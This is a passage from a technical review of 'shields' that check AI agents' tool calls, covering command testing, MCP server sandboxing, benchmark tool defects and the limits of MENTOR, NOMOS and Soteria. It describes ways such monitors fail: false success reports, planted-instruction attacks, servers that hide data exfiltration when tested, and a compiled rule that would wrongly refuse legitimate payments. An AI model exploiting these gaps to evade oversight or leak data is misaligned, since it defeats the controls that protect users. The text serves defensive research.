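An exit code of 0 means the command reports success. The table shows that `rm -f -r` also reports success when p was already missing. A shield can therefore conclude from a success that p doesn't exist afterwards, but not that the command deleted anything.

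`rm` has become several abstract actions. Suppose a rule lets the agent delete files but not directories. If one declaration covered all of `rm`, the shield would have to block every deletion, as with the manage_files tool described earlier. Separate specifications allow it to always permit `rm p`, and to permit `rm -r p` when p is known to be a file.

The runs also provide evidence for frame conditions, which manuals rarely state. The sandbox's layer captures every file the command changed, including files the manual doesn't mention. If the layer shows only that p was deleted, the command changed no other files in that run.

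Caruca's general rule for postconditions joins the recorded changes with "or", which makes it less helpful here. Moving a file removes it from one place and creates it in another, but the postcondition guarantees only that at least one of these changes happened. That is enough to list possible effects, but a shield that needs guaranteed effects would have to check the individual runs.

A correct specification also doesn't help if the shield has the wrong path. Lazarek and colleagues describe an updater for the game platform Steam that contained the line `rm -fr "$STEAMROOT"/*`. When the variable was empty, the shell turned this into `rm -fr /*`, which deleted everything the user had permission to delete. A shield has to check the line after the shell fills in the variables, or assume the path could be any path.

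### How often the specifications were right

Caruca's developers compared its output with hand-written specifications from four existing systems, covering 60 commands in all.

| System | Purpose | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| PaSh | Runs scripts in parallel | 52 of 52 |
| POSH | Speeds up scripts that move much data | 16 of 17 |
| ShellCheck | Finds common mistakes in scripts | 6 of 6 |
| Shseer | Finds dangerous file operations | 18 of 18 |

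Caruca failed only on git, which programmers use to manage versions of their code. Git has to run inside a folder with existing version data, and Caruca's file-system states don't include such a folder.

The result of 92 out of 93 is weaker evidence for shields than it seems, because PaSh and POSH mainly need to know whether a command's work can be divided. Only the 24 specifications for the other two systems test what a shield would use. PaSh's categories could even mislead a shield. The developers say that `cp`, which copies files, belongs among the commands without side effects because it writes only to paths named in its arguments, but `cp` can overwrite an existing file at one of those paths.

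Some of the hand-written specifications were wrong. PaSh's specification treated `grep`, a search command, as handling each line separately, which is false when the flag `-c` makes it count matches. The comparison therefore covered only the invocations in PaSh's benchmarks. Caruca also covers thousands of other invocations, for which there was nothing to compare.

The language model's part was easier to check. Two graduate students spent 80 hours writing the syntax of 120 commands by hand, and the model's version matched theirs completely for 116. One of the other four was `sort`, where the model left out three options. One of these sets the program `sort` uses to compress its temporary files. An agent could use it to start another program, so a shield's specification of `sort` should include it.

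Caruca's reported coverage is 97.78% of the invocations collected from public scripts, but this depends on what counts as the same invocation. Caruca had run only about 10% of them exactly. The share rises to 18% if all paths of the same type are treated as equivalent, and all integers are too. It rises to 94% if all text arguments are also treated as equivalent. But they aren't equivalent for a command like `xargs`, which runs whatever command it is given as an argument. If text arguments count as equivalent only for commands that merely print or filter them, the share is 35%.

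The rest of the 97.78% comes from assuming that the number of arguments doesn't matter. Even `rm` violates this assumption, because with the flag `-I` it asks for confirmation before removing more than three files. Tests with one or two files would suggest that `rm -I` always deletes the files it is given. This mistake is harmless if the rule forbids deletion, but not if the agent must delete its copies of a secret file before sending mail.

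With at most two flags, Caruca finished 103 of the 120 commands within an hour, and the developers project that all would finish within a day except `convert`, an image converter with many options, which would take about 99 hours. With up to four flags, 24 commands would take more than a day. These times are acceptable for a specification that an administrator computes once, and using more computers would shorten them, since the runs are independent.

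### Invocations outside the tested set

Caruca never tries options missing from the manual. GNU `rm`, the standard version on most Linux systems, has one that makes it behave as though a person were typing at a terminal. Meyering (2005), in *Re*, a message to a GNU mailing list, called it undocumented and for testing only. The option still appears in Debian's *isatty.sh*, a test script for `rm`.

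Such a gap makes the specification incomplete, but the shield's model stays sound if the shield assumes the worst about anything untested:

outcomes(a, s) = the observed outcomes, if the tests cover invocation a in state s

outcomes(a, s) = every outcome the model can represent, otherwise

The shield then permits an untested invocation only if no possible outcome could break the rule. It must not ignore an unfamiliar option and apply the specification for the rest of the line. It also can't work out what a combination of options does from what each does alone. For example, according to GNU's manual, `rm -r` does not delete the root directory, which contains all other files, by default. The option `--no-preserve-root` lifts that protection but doesn't let `rm` delete directories without `-r`, so `rm` deletes the root directory only when given both options.

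An agent is likely to produce many untested invocations. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) examined how an agent uses written instructions that contain example commands. In one run, the agent issued 93 commands and copied only 3.2% of them word for word. Another 60.2% recombined documented kinds of command, and the rest were of kinds that weren't in the instructions. Caruca's limits on flags come from scripts written before an agent saw the task, so they may fit an agent's habits less well.

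The choice of commands is a bigger problem. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) counted 153,496 commands that agents used to change something, and only 3.0% of them were `rm`. About 25% ran a script in Python, JavaScript or the shell's own language. The effects of `python3 script.py` depend on the script, so no amount of testing `python3` can determine them. Another 11.6% were git commands, the one case that Caruca couldn't handle.

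The most common action, at 29.2%, was writing a file with `cat`, a command that prints text. In a line such as `cat > notes.txt`, the shell, not `cat`, creates or overwrites the file, so even a perfect specification for `cat` could omit this effect. *FACET* (2026), another analysis of agents' commands, takes redirections and the content of scripts into account when it decides whether a command reads or changes something, and a shield would have to do the same.

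A shield can first run an untested invocation in the sandbox, on a copy of the current files. That single run may reveal a forbidden effect, but it can't rule one out if the result depends on anything that differs between the sandbox and the real system.

### Effects that the tests do not show

Errors are more serious for calls that the tests cover. If such a call can have an outcome that no run showed, the shield's model is unsound.

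Caruca can miss network traffic because, to save time, it records only system calls related to files and to the program's location. If the lookup tool from earlier sections were a shell command, Caruca would classify it as changing nothing, even though the query went out during the test. The set of recorded calls is configurable, so a shield's designer could add those for network connections. The designer should also isolate the sandbox's network, because Caruca's developers list isolation only for files, users and processes, and a test of a mail program might otherwise send real mail.

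Recording outgoing connections is enough to check a rule that nothing may leave the machine, because sending the data is what the rule forbids. Rules about what happens at the other end are harder to check. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) describes a sandbox for MCP servers that logs their requests to outside services, including the parameters. Such a log can show a request to update a calendar event, but not whether the calendar service also emailed the guests. A shield should therefore treat every remote change as possible unless another source rules it out.

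A tool's behavior can also depend on the account, the date or data that the tests lack. It might delete records only for administrators, or upload its log once a week. The lookup tool that stores past answers would be easy to catch, because its store is empty in a fresh sandbox and it has to send out the first query. But a tool that contacts its service only once its store is full would pass. Running more tests with the same account doesn't help much, because they still don't show what the tool does for other accounts.

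A new version of the program can also invalidate the results. *Ubuntu's Rustification Has a New Milestone! Coreutils Migration is Complete* (Rudra, 2026) reports that Ubuntu 26.10 replaces GNU's `cp`, `mv` and `rm` with versions written in Rust. The option `--one-file-system` is meant to make a recursive deletion skip directories on other disks. Version 0.8.0 of the Rust `rm` accepts the option, but its manual page marks it as not implemented. A shield that relied on tests of GNU's version would treat a backup disk as safe from the deletion.

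Manuals don't always warn of such differences. OMG! Ubuntu (2025) reports that the Rust version of `date` returned the current date when asked for the date of a file, which kept some computers from checking for updates. A test could have revealed the bug immediately, but the result would have been out of date once the developers fixed it. An administrator should tie each specification to an exact version and repeat the tests after every update.

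### Running MCP servers in the same way

Unlike shell commands, MCP tools come with input schemas, which supply the syntax that Caruca needs a language model to extract. Observation also works whatever language the server is written in. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) tested nine deliberately vulnerable servers. Its code scanner flagged only the two written in Python, while its operating-system monitor flagged all nine. However, five servers with different flaws received the same risk score, so the monitor may have reacted to something they share, such as how they start. The test also included no harmless servers, so it does not show how often the monitor raises false alarms.

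Ordinary servers are harder to run. In *MCP-SandboxScan*, Tan, Hao and colleagues (2026) started with 100 popular repositories, of which 35 completed a basic scan. Most of the others failed to build or start, some because they needed credentials. In a second round with more calls, the researchers skipped tools whose names or descriptions suggested that they delete, write or execute something. Caruca can run `rm` freely because it can discard the damage, but testers can't discard changes to someone else's server, so such a test leaves out the tools that matter most to a shield.

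The second round covered 33 repositories. In 19 of them, the tools' metadata pointed to communication with outside services, but the tests showed signs of it in only five. The other 14 may well send data when they have the right credentials or arguments, so the lack of signs is weak evidence that they don't. A shield that relied on it would have removed the outgoing data from its model in all 14. The metadata of a separate 14 repositories didn't suggest any outside communication, but the tests found network activity in four of them, and a shield can add that outcome to its model.

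## Written contracts tested against the tools of agent benchmarks

Testers of real MCP servers often have to skip the tools that delete or send things, because they cannot undo the damage. Agent benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which researchers compare agents, use simulated mailboxes, bank accounts and medical records, so a tester can call any tool and start again from a fresh copy. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, a September 2026 audit by three researchers, used these simulations to check written contracts against the tools' actual behavior.

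Their main audit covers 34 tools that should change state, in four benchmarks. MedAgentBench simulates a hospital's record system, tau2-bench simulates customer service, AgentDojo tests resistance to planted instructions, and MM-ToolSandBox tests agents that work with images. The audit includes five of the 511 tools described in *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026). It originally included seven of AgentDojo's 25 state-changing tools, and the auditors later added the other 18.

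### From a line of documentation to a verdict

Each contract is a file of clauses that state a tool's preconditions, its effects and, in frame clauses, what it does not change. It also lists the arguments that should affect the outcome and states how the tool signals success. A clause normally cites the line of text it comes from, and a program checks that the quoted words appear there.

One contract covers refuel_data, a tau2-bench tool that adds mobile data to a phone line. The tool's documentation lists the check "Line status must be Active". The contract turns this into a condition that a program can evaluate, and requires the tool to return an error and change nothing if the condition is false.

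The checker takes a snapshot of the simulated state and builds test calls, or probes, from the values in it. For each precondition, it makes one call that satisfies the condition and one that violates it. It also makes an ordinary call that meets all the preconditions. For each argument that should matter, it makes several calls that differ only in that argument. Every probe starts in a fresh environment, and the checker saves the state before and after.

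For refuel_data, the checker found a customer with a suspended line and requested 40 GB. The tool reported success, and the state after the call included 40 GB of added data and a new $80 bill, so the checker recorded a violation. The source code still contained the lines that should have refused the call, but a developer had disabled them.

A clause can also pass, or be untestable because no probe reached a state where the checker could evaluate it. In tau2-bench, 96 of 180 clause results were untestable. A shield's designer has to treat these as unknown.

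Frame clauses, which specify what a tool must leave unchanged, get the weakest test, although a shield depends on them heavily. The checker evaluates them only on the ordinary call. Nothing in the documentation for refuel_data supports its two frame clauses, so the auditors had to rely on their own judgment. Their contract language also can't express "no other reservation changes", because it can't exempt the one reservation that should change. The contract for canceling a flight instead has a weaker clause about an unrelated part of the database, so a tool that also canceled someone else's booking could pass.

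### Why a person confirms each finding

The checker also has a static half, which searches the code, without running it, for five suspicious patterns, such as a disabled check or an argument that appears only in log messages or in the reply. On 49 tools, it raised 23 flags, nine of them false. It flagged 14 of the 17 places where the auditors confirmed a defect, but they had modeled several of the patterns on defects they already knew.

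A pattern in the code can't show whether the tool's interface discloses a simplification. The auditors consider a simplification harmless if it is described in text the agent can read, which excludes comments in the source code. Developers can therefore repair a defect by changing either the code or the text, and either repair would help a shield. For example, if developers documented that refuel_data also bills suspended lines, the shield's model could include that outcome.

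Running the tool can also mislead. The auditors tried the checker on five harmless cases that resembled defects, and it flagged two. In one of them, the probe set a reservation's baggage counts to the values they already had. The state didn't change, so the checker reported an ignored argument. A violation therefore counts as a finding only after a person has confirmed it in the source.

### The defect classes and their effect on a shield

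| Class | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored argument | The resulting state is the same for different values of an argument that should matter | AgentDojo's reserve_car_rental doesn't store the end time |
| Partial effect | One advertised effect happens and another doesn't | AgentDojo's cancel_calendar_event marks an event as canceled but leaves it in the listings |
| Phantom effect | The tool reports success, but the advertised change is absent | MedAgentBench confirms orders without storing them |
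| Unenforced precondition | The call goes ahead although a stated condition is false | tau2-bench's refuel_data bills a suspended line |
| Invariant break | Permitted calls make a standing rule of the environment false | Planted defects only |
| Reset leak | A reset doesn't restore the initial state | Planted defects only |

A phantom effect wrongly permits later calls. In MedAgentBench, an agent can send requests to record a measurement, order a test or prescribe a drug. The benchmark checks only that each request is readable data, then reports that the request executed successfully. The benchmark's paper explains this deliberate simplification, but nothing the agent reads mentions it. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, ran two small models through 1,000 attempts at the benchmark's tasks. The agents sent 189 service orders, and the record system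 contained none of them afterwards.

Suppose a rule allows an agent to prescribe a drug only after it has recorded the patient's blood pressure. If the recording tool reports success but leaves the record empty, the shield's model still moves to "recorded" and the shield permits the prescription. The make_backup tool caused the same error.

Phantom effects can also come from a layer between the agent and a working system. Bellibatlu and colleagues sent the same order to two addresses on the record server that MedAgentBench uses. The server created the order at one address and rejected it at the other, but the benchmark would have reported both to the agent as successful. Outside benchmarks, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, examined 15 scientific tools for calls that appear successful but are missing some information or functionality.

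Partial effects are harder to notice because a check may find the part that did happen. Suppose an agent may share a calendar with an outsider only after canceling a confidential meeting. AgentDojo's tool changes the meeting's status to "canceled" but leaves the meeting in the calendar. Even a shield that checked the status would permit the sharing, and the outsider would be able to see the meeting.

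If a tool ignores an argument, a shield's model of the tool can include an effect that doesn't happen or omit one that does. AgentDojo's update_scheduled_transaction can make a payment recurring, but it ignores a request to stop the recurrence and still reports an update. A shield that relied on this report would wrongly record that the agent had stopped the payments. If a deletion tool ignored an argument that should make it only list the files, the shield's model would omit the possibility that the call deletes them.

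When a tool does not enforce a documented precondition, a model built from its documentation also misses a possible effect. The documentation of refuel_data gives only one outcome for a suspended line, an error with no change, so the model leaves out the $80 bill. A frame violation has the same consequence, since the tool changes something that the contract lists as unchanged. The audit has no separate class for tools that do everything they promise and something more, and none of the confirmed defects is of this kind. This may be because frame clauses were only lightly tested. Benchmark tools are also simplified stand-ins, which are more likely to do too little than too much. Among the public tools that DCIChecker found inconsistent, about a quarter had undeclared side effects.

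### What the audit found

The main audit confirmed seven tool defects and one flaw in a benchmark's grader. People found seven of these eight by reading source code, and the static half found the other. The dynamic checker mostly confirmed what the auditors already knew. It discovered only the calendar defect, among 12 AgentDojo tools that the auditors had selected before examining any of them.

At least five of AgentDojo's 25 state-changing tools differ from their documentation. The true number may be higher, because the checker crashed on three tools and misses many defects. When the auditors planted 51 defects in real benchmark tools, the checker detected 11 and missed 33, and the other seven were untestable or caused errors. In 29 of the 33 misses, a contract clause covered the planted change, but no probe revealed any difference in behavior. A pass therefore gives a shield's designer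 little assurance that a tool behaves as documented.

The effect on scores is clearest in MedAgentBench, whose grader accepts the success message as evidence that the action happened. Its published success rates for actions, which range from 0% to 71% across 12 models, measure how often an agent sent the right request. No record changed in any of those runs.

In tau2-bench, 1,120 of the 2,285 generated telecom tasks have a reference solution that calls refuel_data. They all make the same call on an active line, which doesn't expose the defect. The auditors altered these solutions to suspend the line before the call and reactivate it afterwards. The benchmark's evaluator passed all 1,120 altered solutions with the defective tool and failed all of them with the repaired one. They would presumably also fail under a shield that enforced the documented rule, because it would block the refuel.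 The experiment shows that the evaluator can pass solutions that rely on the defect, but not that any published score would have been different.

### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose a tester calls the dictionary tool lookup 300 times, records all network traffic and sees no data go out. If each call independently sends data with probability p, the chance of seeing nothing in n calls is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the same 95% upper bound on p as for a sample of correct hints, roughly 3/n, or just under 1% for 300 calls. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the 3/n rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, likewise requires 300 failure-free uses for 95% confidence, and 460 for 99%.

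A rate of 1% is high for a tool that an agent calls often. The chance of at least one occurrence in 50 calls is about 39%, as with 50 hints. Reducing this chance to 1% would require a rate of about 0.02% per call, and showing that would take about 15,000 clean trials. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* applies similar calculations to systems such as aircraft controls. If the acceptable chance of failure is one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, testing a single copy would take over a million years.

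### When the calculation fails

The bound holds only if the trials are independent and representative of future calls. The 1,120 reference calls to refuel_data are all the same call on an active line, so they give no information about how often the tool wrongly bills a suspended line. That error occurs every time the tool is called on a suspended line, but the formula would put its rate below 0.27% because it never occurred in the reference calls.

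Real software can have triggers that are much harder to guess. Ladkin describes programs with a hidden maintenance mode that a specific combination of inputs switches on. The operating records a customer receives usually contain no example of it. If that combination occasionally turns up in the customer's use, the program will fail despite its clean record. The trigger can also lie outside the inputs. In another of Ladkin's cases, developers had deliberately avoided any dependence on GPS, but the program stopped working properly when assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

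The calculation treats future calls as random draws, but a shield's proof is meant to hold whatever the agent proposes. An agent that follows planted instructions may make exactly the call that sets off the effect, so a trigger that is rare in ordinary use can occur in every call.

The trials must also start from a known state, and the tester must detect every occurrence of the effect. A lookup tool that stores past answers violates the first condition if it keeps them between trials. The audit's method would violate the second condition for a lookup tool, because a snapshot of the simulated state doesn't show an outgoing query.

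Trials of one version of a tool don't count as trials of the next. Tool descriptions are a poor signal for when to test again, because a server's code can change while its description stays the same. Bharti, whose measurements Afsar cites, followed 19,099 registered servers for 89 days and found that only 8.6% rewrote their descriptions. The audit's results also apply only to the versions tested. The auditors reported defects to three of the benchmark teams in September 2026, and any repair would make the old verdicts obsolete.

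Running more trials doesn't help if a server deliberately hides what it does. A hostile server might detect a test by its new account, invented data or rapid series of calls, and send data out only when it finds none of these signs. The leak rate would then be zero in testing, however long the test, and could be 100% in use.

The 300-trial calculation also works only for effects that somebody named in advance. *STADS* (2018) estimates the risk from effects nobody has thought of by treating each new behavior as a newly discovered species. One of its estimators, Good-Turing, divides the number of behaviors seen exactly once by the number of trials. If 300 calls produce four kinds of state change that appear once each, the chance that the next call shows something new is about 4/300, or 1.3%. This estimate, too, applies only to calls like those in the test and to changes that the tester records.

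### When author and tester share a misunderstanding

Testing a contract shows whether the tool violates the clauses somebody wrote. In the audit, people or AI sessions wrote the clauses from the tool's advertised text. The lookup tool's description doesn't mention the outgoing query, so an author would probably write no clause about it, and every probe would pass.

The auditors measured this kind of gap by introducing changes, chosen without regard to their six classes, into a small set of artificial tools. The checker missed 225 of the 229 changes that altered a tool's behavior. No clause covered 119 of the missed changes, so more probes of the same contracts would not have caught them.

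A second author is a useful check only if the two authors make different mistakes. The auditors had two sets of AI sessions, all from one model family, write contracts for the same tools. In the uncontaminated part of the comparison, the verdicts from the two sets of contracts matched in 98 of 99 cases. This shows that the model family translates a sentence into a clause consistently, but both sets of sessions could have misread the sentence in the same way.

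In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, recounted in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), separately written programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than chance would predict, although software engineers had hoped such programs would fail independently. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) lists shared readings of ambiguous specifications among the causes. Language models also share errors. In one comparison in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two related models gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors, so replacing both author and tester with better models may not make the two more independent.

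The tester therefore needs a source of information other than the tool's description. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) finds that test authors must guess at cases a task description leaves open, and that a short list of explicit rules improves their tests. A shield already has such a list in the outcomes it must prevent. For lookup, a tester who started from the rule that nothing may leave the machine would record network traffic even if the contract didn't mention it. Comparing the entire state before and after each call, instead of only the parts a clause mentions, would also expose changes the contract's author never considered.

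## What current shields take as given about tools

Three shields from October and November 2026 do not test the tools they govern. Each checks its own rules carefully but relies at some point on a fact about a tool that nobody has checked.

A program can check a rule by comparing it with the documents that describe the tool, for example to see whether the argument named in the rule exists. Somebody still has to check whether those documents match what the tool does, by reading its code or running it. If the documents are wrong, a rule can fit them perfectly and still protect nothing.

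### MENTOR: a booking counts once the tool confirms it

MENTOR, the shield for written procedures, works from a procedure manual and the tool schemas. A language model translates them into formal rules. A second model writes sample runs and labels each one compliant or not. A program compares these labels with the results the rules give, and a third model resolves any disagreements. MENTOR then uses the finished rules to compute the game between agent and environment, once for each manual.

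Besides the distance check and the duty to book, the travel example of Anand and colleagues has a third rule, which forbids flights on routes under 500 km. For a given route, the distance check, the flight ban and the duty to book become:

¬(booked_train ∨ booked_flight) W checked_distance

G (distance_small → G ¬booked_flight)

F (booked_train_ok ∨ booked_flight_ok)

W means that the left side must hold until the right side becomes true, G means "from here on, always", and F means "at some point before the end".

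Each proposition in these formulas belongs to a particular tool. At a given step, booked_flight is true if the agent called book_flight for the route, and booked_flight_ok is true if the result of that call also confirms success. A program reads results that are structured data. For free-text results, such as the distance check in this example, a language model called the labeler assigns one of a few fixed labels, or none. Either way, the only evidence of a booking is the result the tool returns.

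The shield can't detect a false confirmation, because MENTOR's abstract state depends only on the transcript of calls and results. Its proof therefore shows only that the calls and reported results will comply with the rules, regardless of what has happened at the airline.

The labeler can also misread a report. In one test domain, an agent built on Qwen3 had an 80% chance of completing a task compliantly three times in a row when GPT-4.1 did the labeling. The chance was between 2% and 7% with each of five open-weight models as the labeler, but 68% with a small open-weight model trained for the job.

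A missing report can be as dangerous as a false one. In the example's rules, checked_distance requires only that the agent made the call, and distance_small becomes true only if the reported distance is below 500 km. If the distance service returns an error or the labeler assigns no label, the agent has still met the first rule and the second never takes effect, so the shield would permit a flight between two cities 100 km apart. A stricter rule would forbid flights until a result confirms a distance of at least 500 km. It would rely on the same tool, but a missing answer would block the flight.

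MENTOR can also miss an effect that comes from an unexpected tool. Suppose a manual forbids sending anything out after the agent has read a secret file. The translating model has to decide from the tools' schemas alone which ones count as sending. It would include send_mail and probably leave out lookup, the dictionary tool that passes its queries to an outside service. The sample runs are unlikely to expose the mistake, because a language model invents the tool results in them.

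Anand and colleagues call their framework "formally assisted" and don't claim that it guarantees compliance with the manual. They write that a successful translation is some evidence that the rules agree with the manual, but not proof that the rules capture every requirement. They also note that the labeler adds variability. The limitations they list mostly concern the reading of texts and don't include tools that report falsely. On the main benchmark, the shield lets the agent stop after 25 calls even without a booking, so the duty to book is weaker than its formula suggests. MENTOR does improve compliance. In one domain, it raised GPT-5.4 mini's chance of completing a task compliantly in all five runs from 62% to 77%.

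Anand and colleagues found a faulty tool in a benchmark called SOP-Bench. The tool, registerPatient, is supposed to register a patient using the results of earlier lookups, such as whether the insurance is valid. The benchmark's version ignores its inputs and returns the correct stored answer for the patient, and the scoring program checks only that answer. Without a shield, 68% of the Qwen3 runs scored as successful included a registerPatient call whose inputs contradicted the lookups. MENTOR blocked such calls because one of its rules compares the inputs with the lookup results. That rule caught the agent's error, but the researchers discovered the fault in the tool only when they analyzed the runs.

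### NOMOS: rules checked against schemas

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) compiles a written policy into a gate that decides on each tool call within microseconds, without a language model. Each rule names a condition and a set of tools, and either forbids those tools while the condition holds or blocks them until the condition holds. For example, the airline policy says that customers can't modify basic economy flights, so a rule forbids update_reservation_flights while the reservation is in basic economy. A language model proposes the rules, but it has to choose each condition from a list that a person has prepared.

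The compiler then compares every proposed rule with the tool schemas and a few prepared tables. Yu and colleagues compiled the airline and retail policies of tau2-bench, the customer-service benchmark from the previous section, and counted these structural defects:

| Defect in the proposed rule | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| It blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| It demands user confirmation for read-only tools | 5 | 0 |
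| It reads an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| No available tool could ever satisfy it | 5 | 0 |
| It covers all tools and the compiler can't narrow it down | 11 | 2 |
| Total repaired or rejected | 29 of 79 (36.7%) | 7 of 53 (13.2%) |

One retail rule blocked every tool until the agent had authenticated the customer. That included the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could have proceeded. The compiler removed those two tools from the rule and kept the rest. It also merged duplicates and dropped proposals that appeared in only a minority of samples, which left 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks for a separate batch of proposals, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function.

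The checks are valuable, and they take little compute because they only compare names. They compare rules with schemas, but no step checks the schemas or tables against the tools.

This matters most for the division into read-only and state-changing tools. When a rule demands confirmation, the compiler limits it to a set W of state-changing tools:

covered tools = proposed tools ∩ W

The compiler takes W as an input and never tests it. When Yu and colleagues measure violations, they count a tool as state-changing if the benchmark labels it WRITE, as it does for six airline tools. The finished airline rule on confirmation also covers six tools, so W presumably comes from the same labels. If so, NOMOS relies on labels that developers attach to tools, like the Model Context Protocol's readOnlyHint.

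A false label makes this repair dangerous. The invented tool query_user_profile is described as looking up a user, but it deletes the record. Suppose the policy requires confirmation before any change to the database, and the language model cautiously applies the rule to every tool. If query_user_profile is labeled read-only, the compiler removes it from the rule. The gate repeats this repair whenever it loads a rule file, so an administrator who distrusts the tool would have to correct the label rather than add the tool back by hand.

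The published results could not reveal such an error. Among state-changing calls, the gate reduced violations from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline domain and from 30.8% to 6.9% in retail. Yu and colleagues measured this with separate hand-written rules, to avoid grading the gate by its own rules. But the measurement ignores every call to a tool without the WRITE label, so a deletion through query_user_profile would not count as a state-changing call or a violation.

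The check on arguments can prevent serious harm, but it has a similar limit because it works only when a tool has the argument that the check reads. On AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions, one condition read an argument called "recipient" to test whether the user knew a message's recipient. Several Slack tools have no such argument, so the rule never took effect for them, and attacks succeeded in 15 of 105 combinations of a task and an attack. A comparison of argument names exposed the mismatch. After the compiler substituted a broader condition, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 14.3% of ordinary tasks, down from 57.1%.

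However, a matching name doesn't show that the tool uses the argument. AgentDojo's reserve_car_rental accepts an end time but doesn't store it. A rule that limits rentals to one week would pass the check, and the gate would enforce it on a value that doesn't affect the reservation.

At run time, the gate takes its facts only from the user's messages and from structured fields in tool results. It never records the agent's claims, so a planted instruction can't cause it to record a false claim by the agent that the user has approved a payment. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the gate accepts the structured fields without checking them. Their banking policy allows payments to anyone in the account's transaction history, so an attacker could become an allowed payee by first sending the user a payment. The attacks in AgentDojo can't create transactions, so the experiments did not test this.

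In one respect, the gate does not rely on what a tool reports. Each user confirmation allows only one call, even if the tool returns an error. In one recorded run, a booking failed because of a formatting mistake, and the gate blocked the agent when it tried again without telling the user. If the error message had been false and the first call had made the booking, the block would also have given the user a chance to notice before the agent made another.

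NOMOS can also replay its rules over recorded conversations to find rules that refuse legitimate work. In a trial compilation for a telecom company, the replay exposed a rule that would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs. The rule reversed a sentence of the policy by forbidding payment requests for overdue bills. But a run counted as successful if the benchmark's scoring program passed it, so the replay tests the rule against that score and not against each tool's effects.

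### Soteria: plans proved from contracts

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) does much of its checking before the agent calls any tool. The agent first writes a plan, a small program of tool calls that branches on their results. Dafny, an automated program verifier, checks the plan against the policy and the tools' contracts. A monitor also checks each call at run time, because the agent may depart from the plan or the verifier may not finish its proof.

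The contract of a tool a consists of a precondition Pₐ, which restricts the inputs, and a postcondition Qₐ, which describes how the output relates to them. For example, a payment tool may require a positive amount and guarantee that it returns a confirmation number.

The verifier goes through the plan and keeps a formula Σ that describes everything known so far. Suppose the plan calls tool a with inputs v on a branch with condition g. The verifier must then prove

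Σ ∧ g ⇒ Pₐ(v)

and continues after the call with

Σ′ = Σ ∧ g ∧ Qₐ(v, r)

where r is the result. Every postcondition thus becomes a premise for the rest of the proof, so a contract that guarantees too much makes later steps easier to prove. The verifier also requires that the plan can reach every step, which would expose a postcondition that contradicts the rest. It can't detect one that is consistent but false.

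Under one airline rule, the agent may cancel a reservation only if the customer hasn't flown any part of it. Soteria's formal version requires that a tool called No-Flown has returned "true" for the same reservation before every cancellation. Dafny rejects a plan that omits the call to this tool. For a plan that includes it, the proof establishes that the tool will have returned "true" before any cancellation, and the contracts have to establish that this result is correct.

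He and colleagues state their guarantee in prose rather than as a numbered theorem. Any execution that follows a fully verified plan satisfies all the policy rules, provided that:

- whenever a tool's inputs satisfy Pₐ, its result satisfies Qₐ;
- any step that the plan leaves to a language model produces an answer that meets its stated conditions;
- the plan contains no loops.

Soteria rejects plans with loops, and it halts if a language model's answers keep failing their conditions. But it can't confirm before calling a tool that the tool will meet its contract.

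A language model drafts the contracts from the tools' input and output types and the developers' comments in the code. People then inspect the drafts, which took a few hours for each of three benchmarks. They also go through the policy clause by clause to check that the formal rules cover it. This can uncover a missing rule or a bad translation, but it doesn't include running the tools to see whether the comments are true.

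Even an accurate contract can leave out a tool's harmful effects. The formal model by He and colleagues includes an environment that each call may change, but its contracts describe only inputs and outputs. An accurate contract for lookup might say that the tool takes a term and returns its definition. Suppose a policy forbids any call to send_mail after the agent has read a secret file. A plan that reads the file and then calls lookup satisfies this policy, and all the conditions of the guarantee can hold even if lookup sends the secret off the machine.

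In tests with four language models on 207 tasks, Soteria reached 100% conformance, meaning no run violated a rule. The monitor enforces the same rules that define conformance, so this result mainly shows that the monitor works. Soteria also completed more tasks than the other methods in most comparisons, because the plan specifies what the agent should do after a blocked call.

### When a result breaks the contract

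Unlike MENTOR and NOMOS, Soteria checks some claims about tools while the tools run. After each call, its monitor compares the result with the tool's postcondition. For example, if the tool for canceling reservations returns a reservation whose status isn't "cancelled", Soteria ends the run. He et al. reason that such a result shows the contract is wrong, so the plan's proof is no longer reliable.

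This check happens after the tool has acted, and it covers only what the tool returns. A phantom effect, where a tool reports a change it hasn't made, passes the check unless the result reveals it. If make_backup writes an empty archive and returns "success", the result satisfies a postcondition that requires the word "success". A postcondition that requires a file size above zero would catch the error, provided the tool reports the correct size.

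Soteria's rules for the Toolathlon benchmark come close to an independent check by requiring the agent to read a file back after writing it. As He and colleagues formulate it, the rule requires only that the read takes place, so a tool that reported success without saving anything would still pass if the agent then tried to read the missing file. Their rule language can compare one call's output with another call's input, so a stricter rule could require the text read to match the text written.

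*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) treats a broken postcondition differently. It discards the result, leaves its record of the world unchanged and lets the agent continue. This keeps bad data out of the record, but it doesn't undo the call. If a payment tool transfers the money but returns a garbled receipt, the record still shows no payment, so the precondition for paying still holds and the agent may pay again. A shield should instead assume that any of the tool's possible effects may have occurred, as it would for an untested command.

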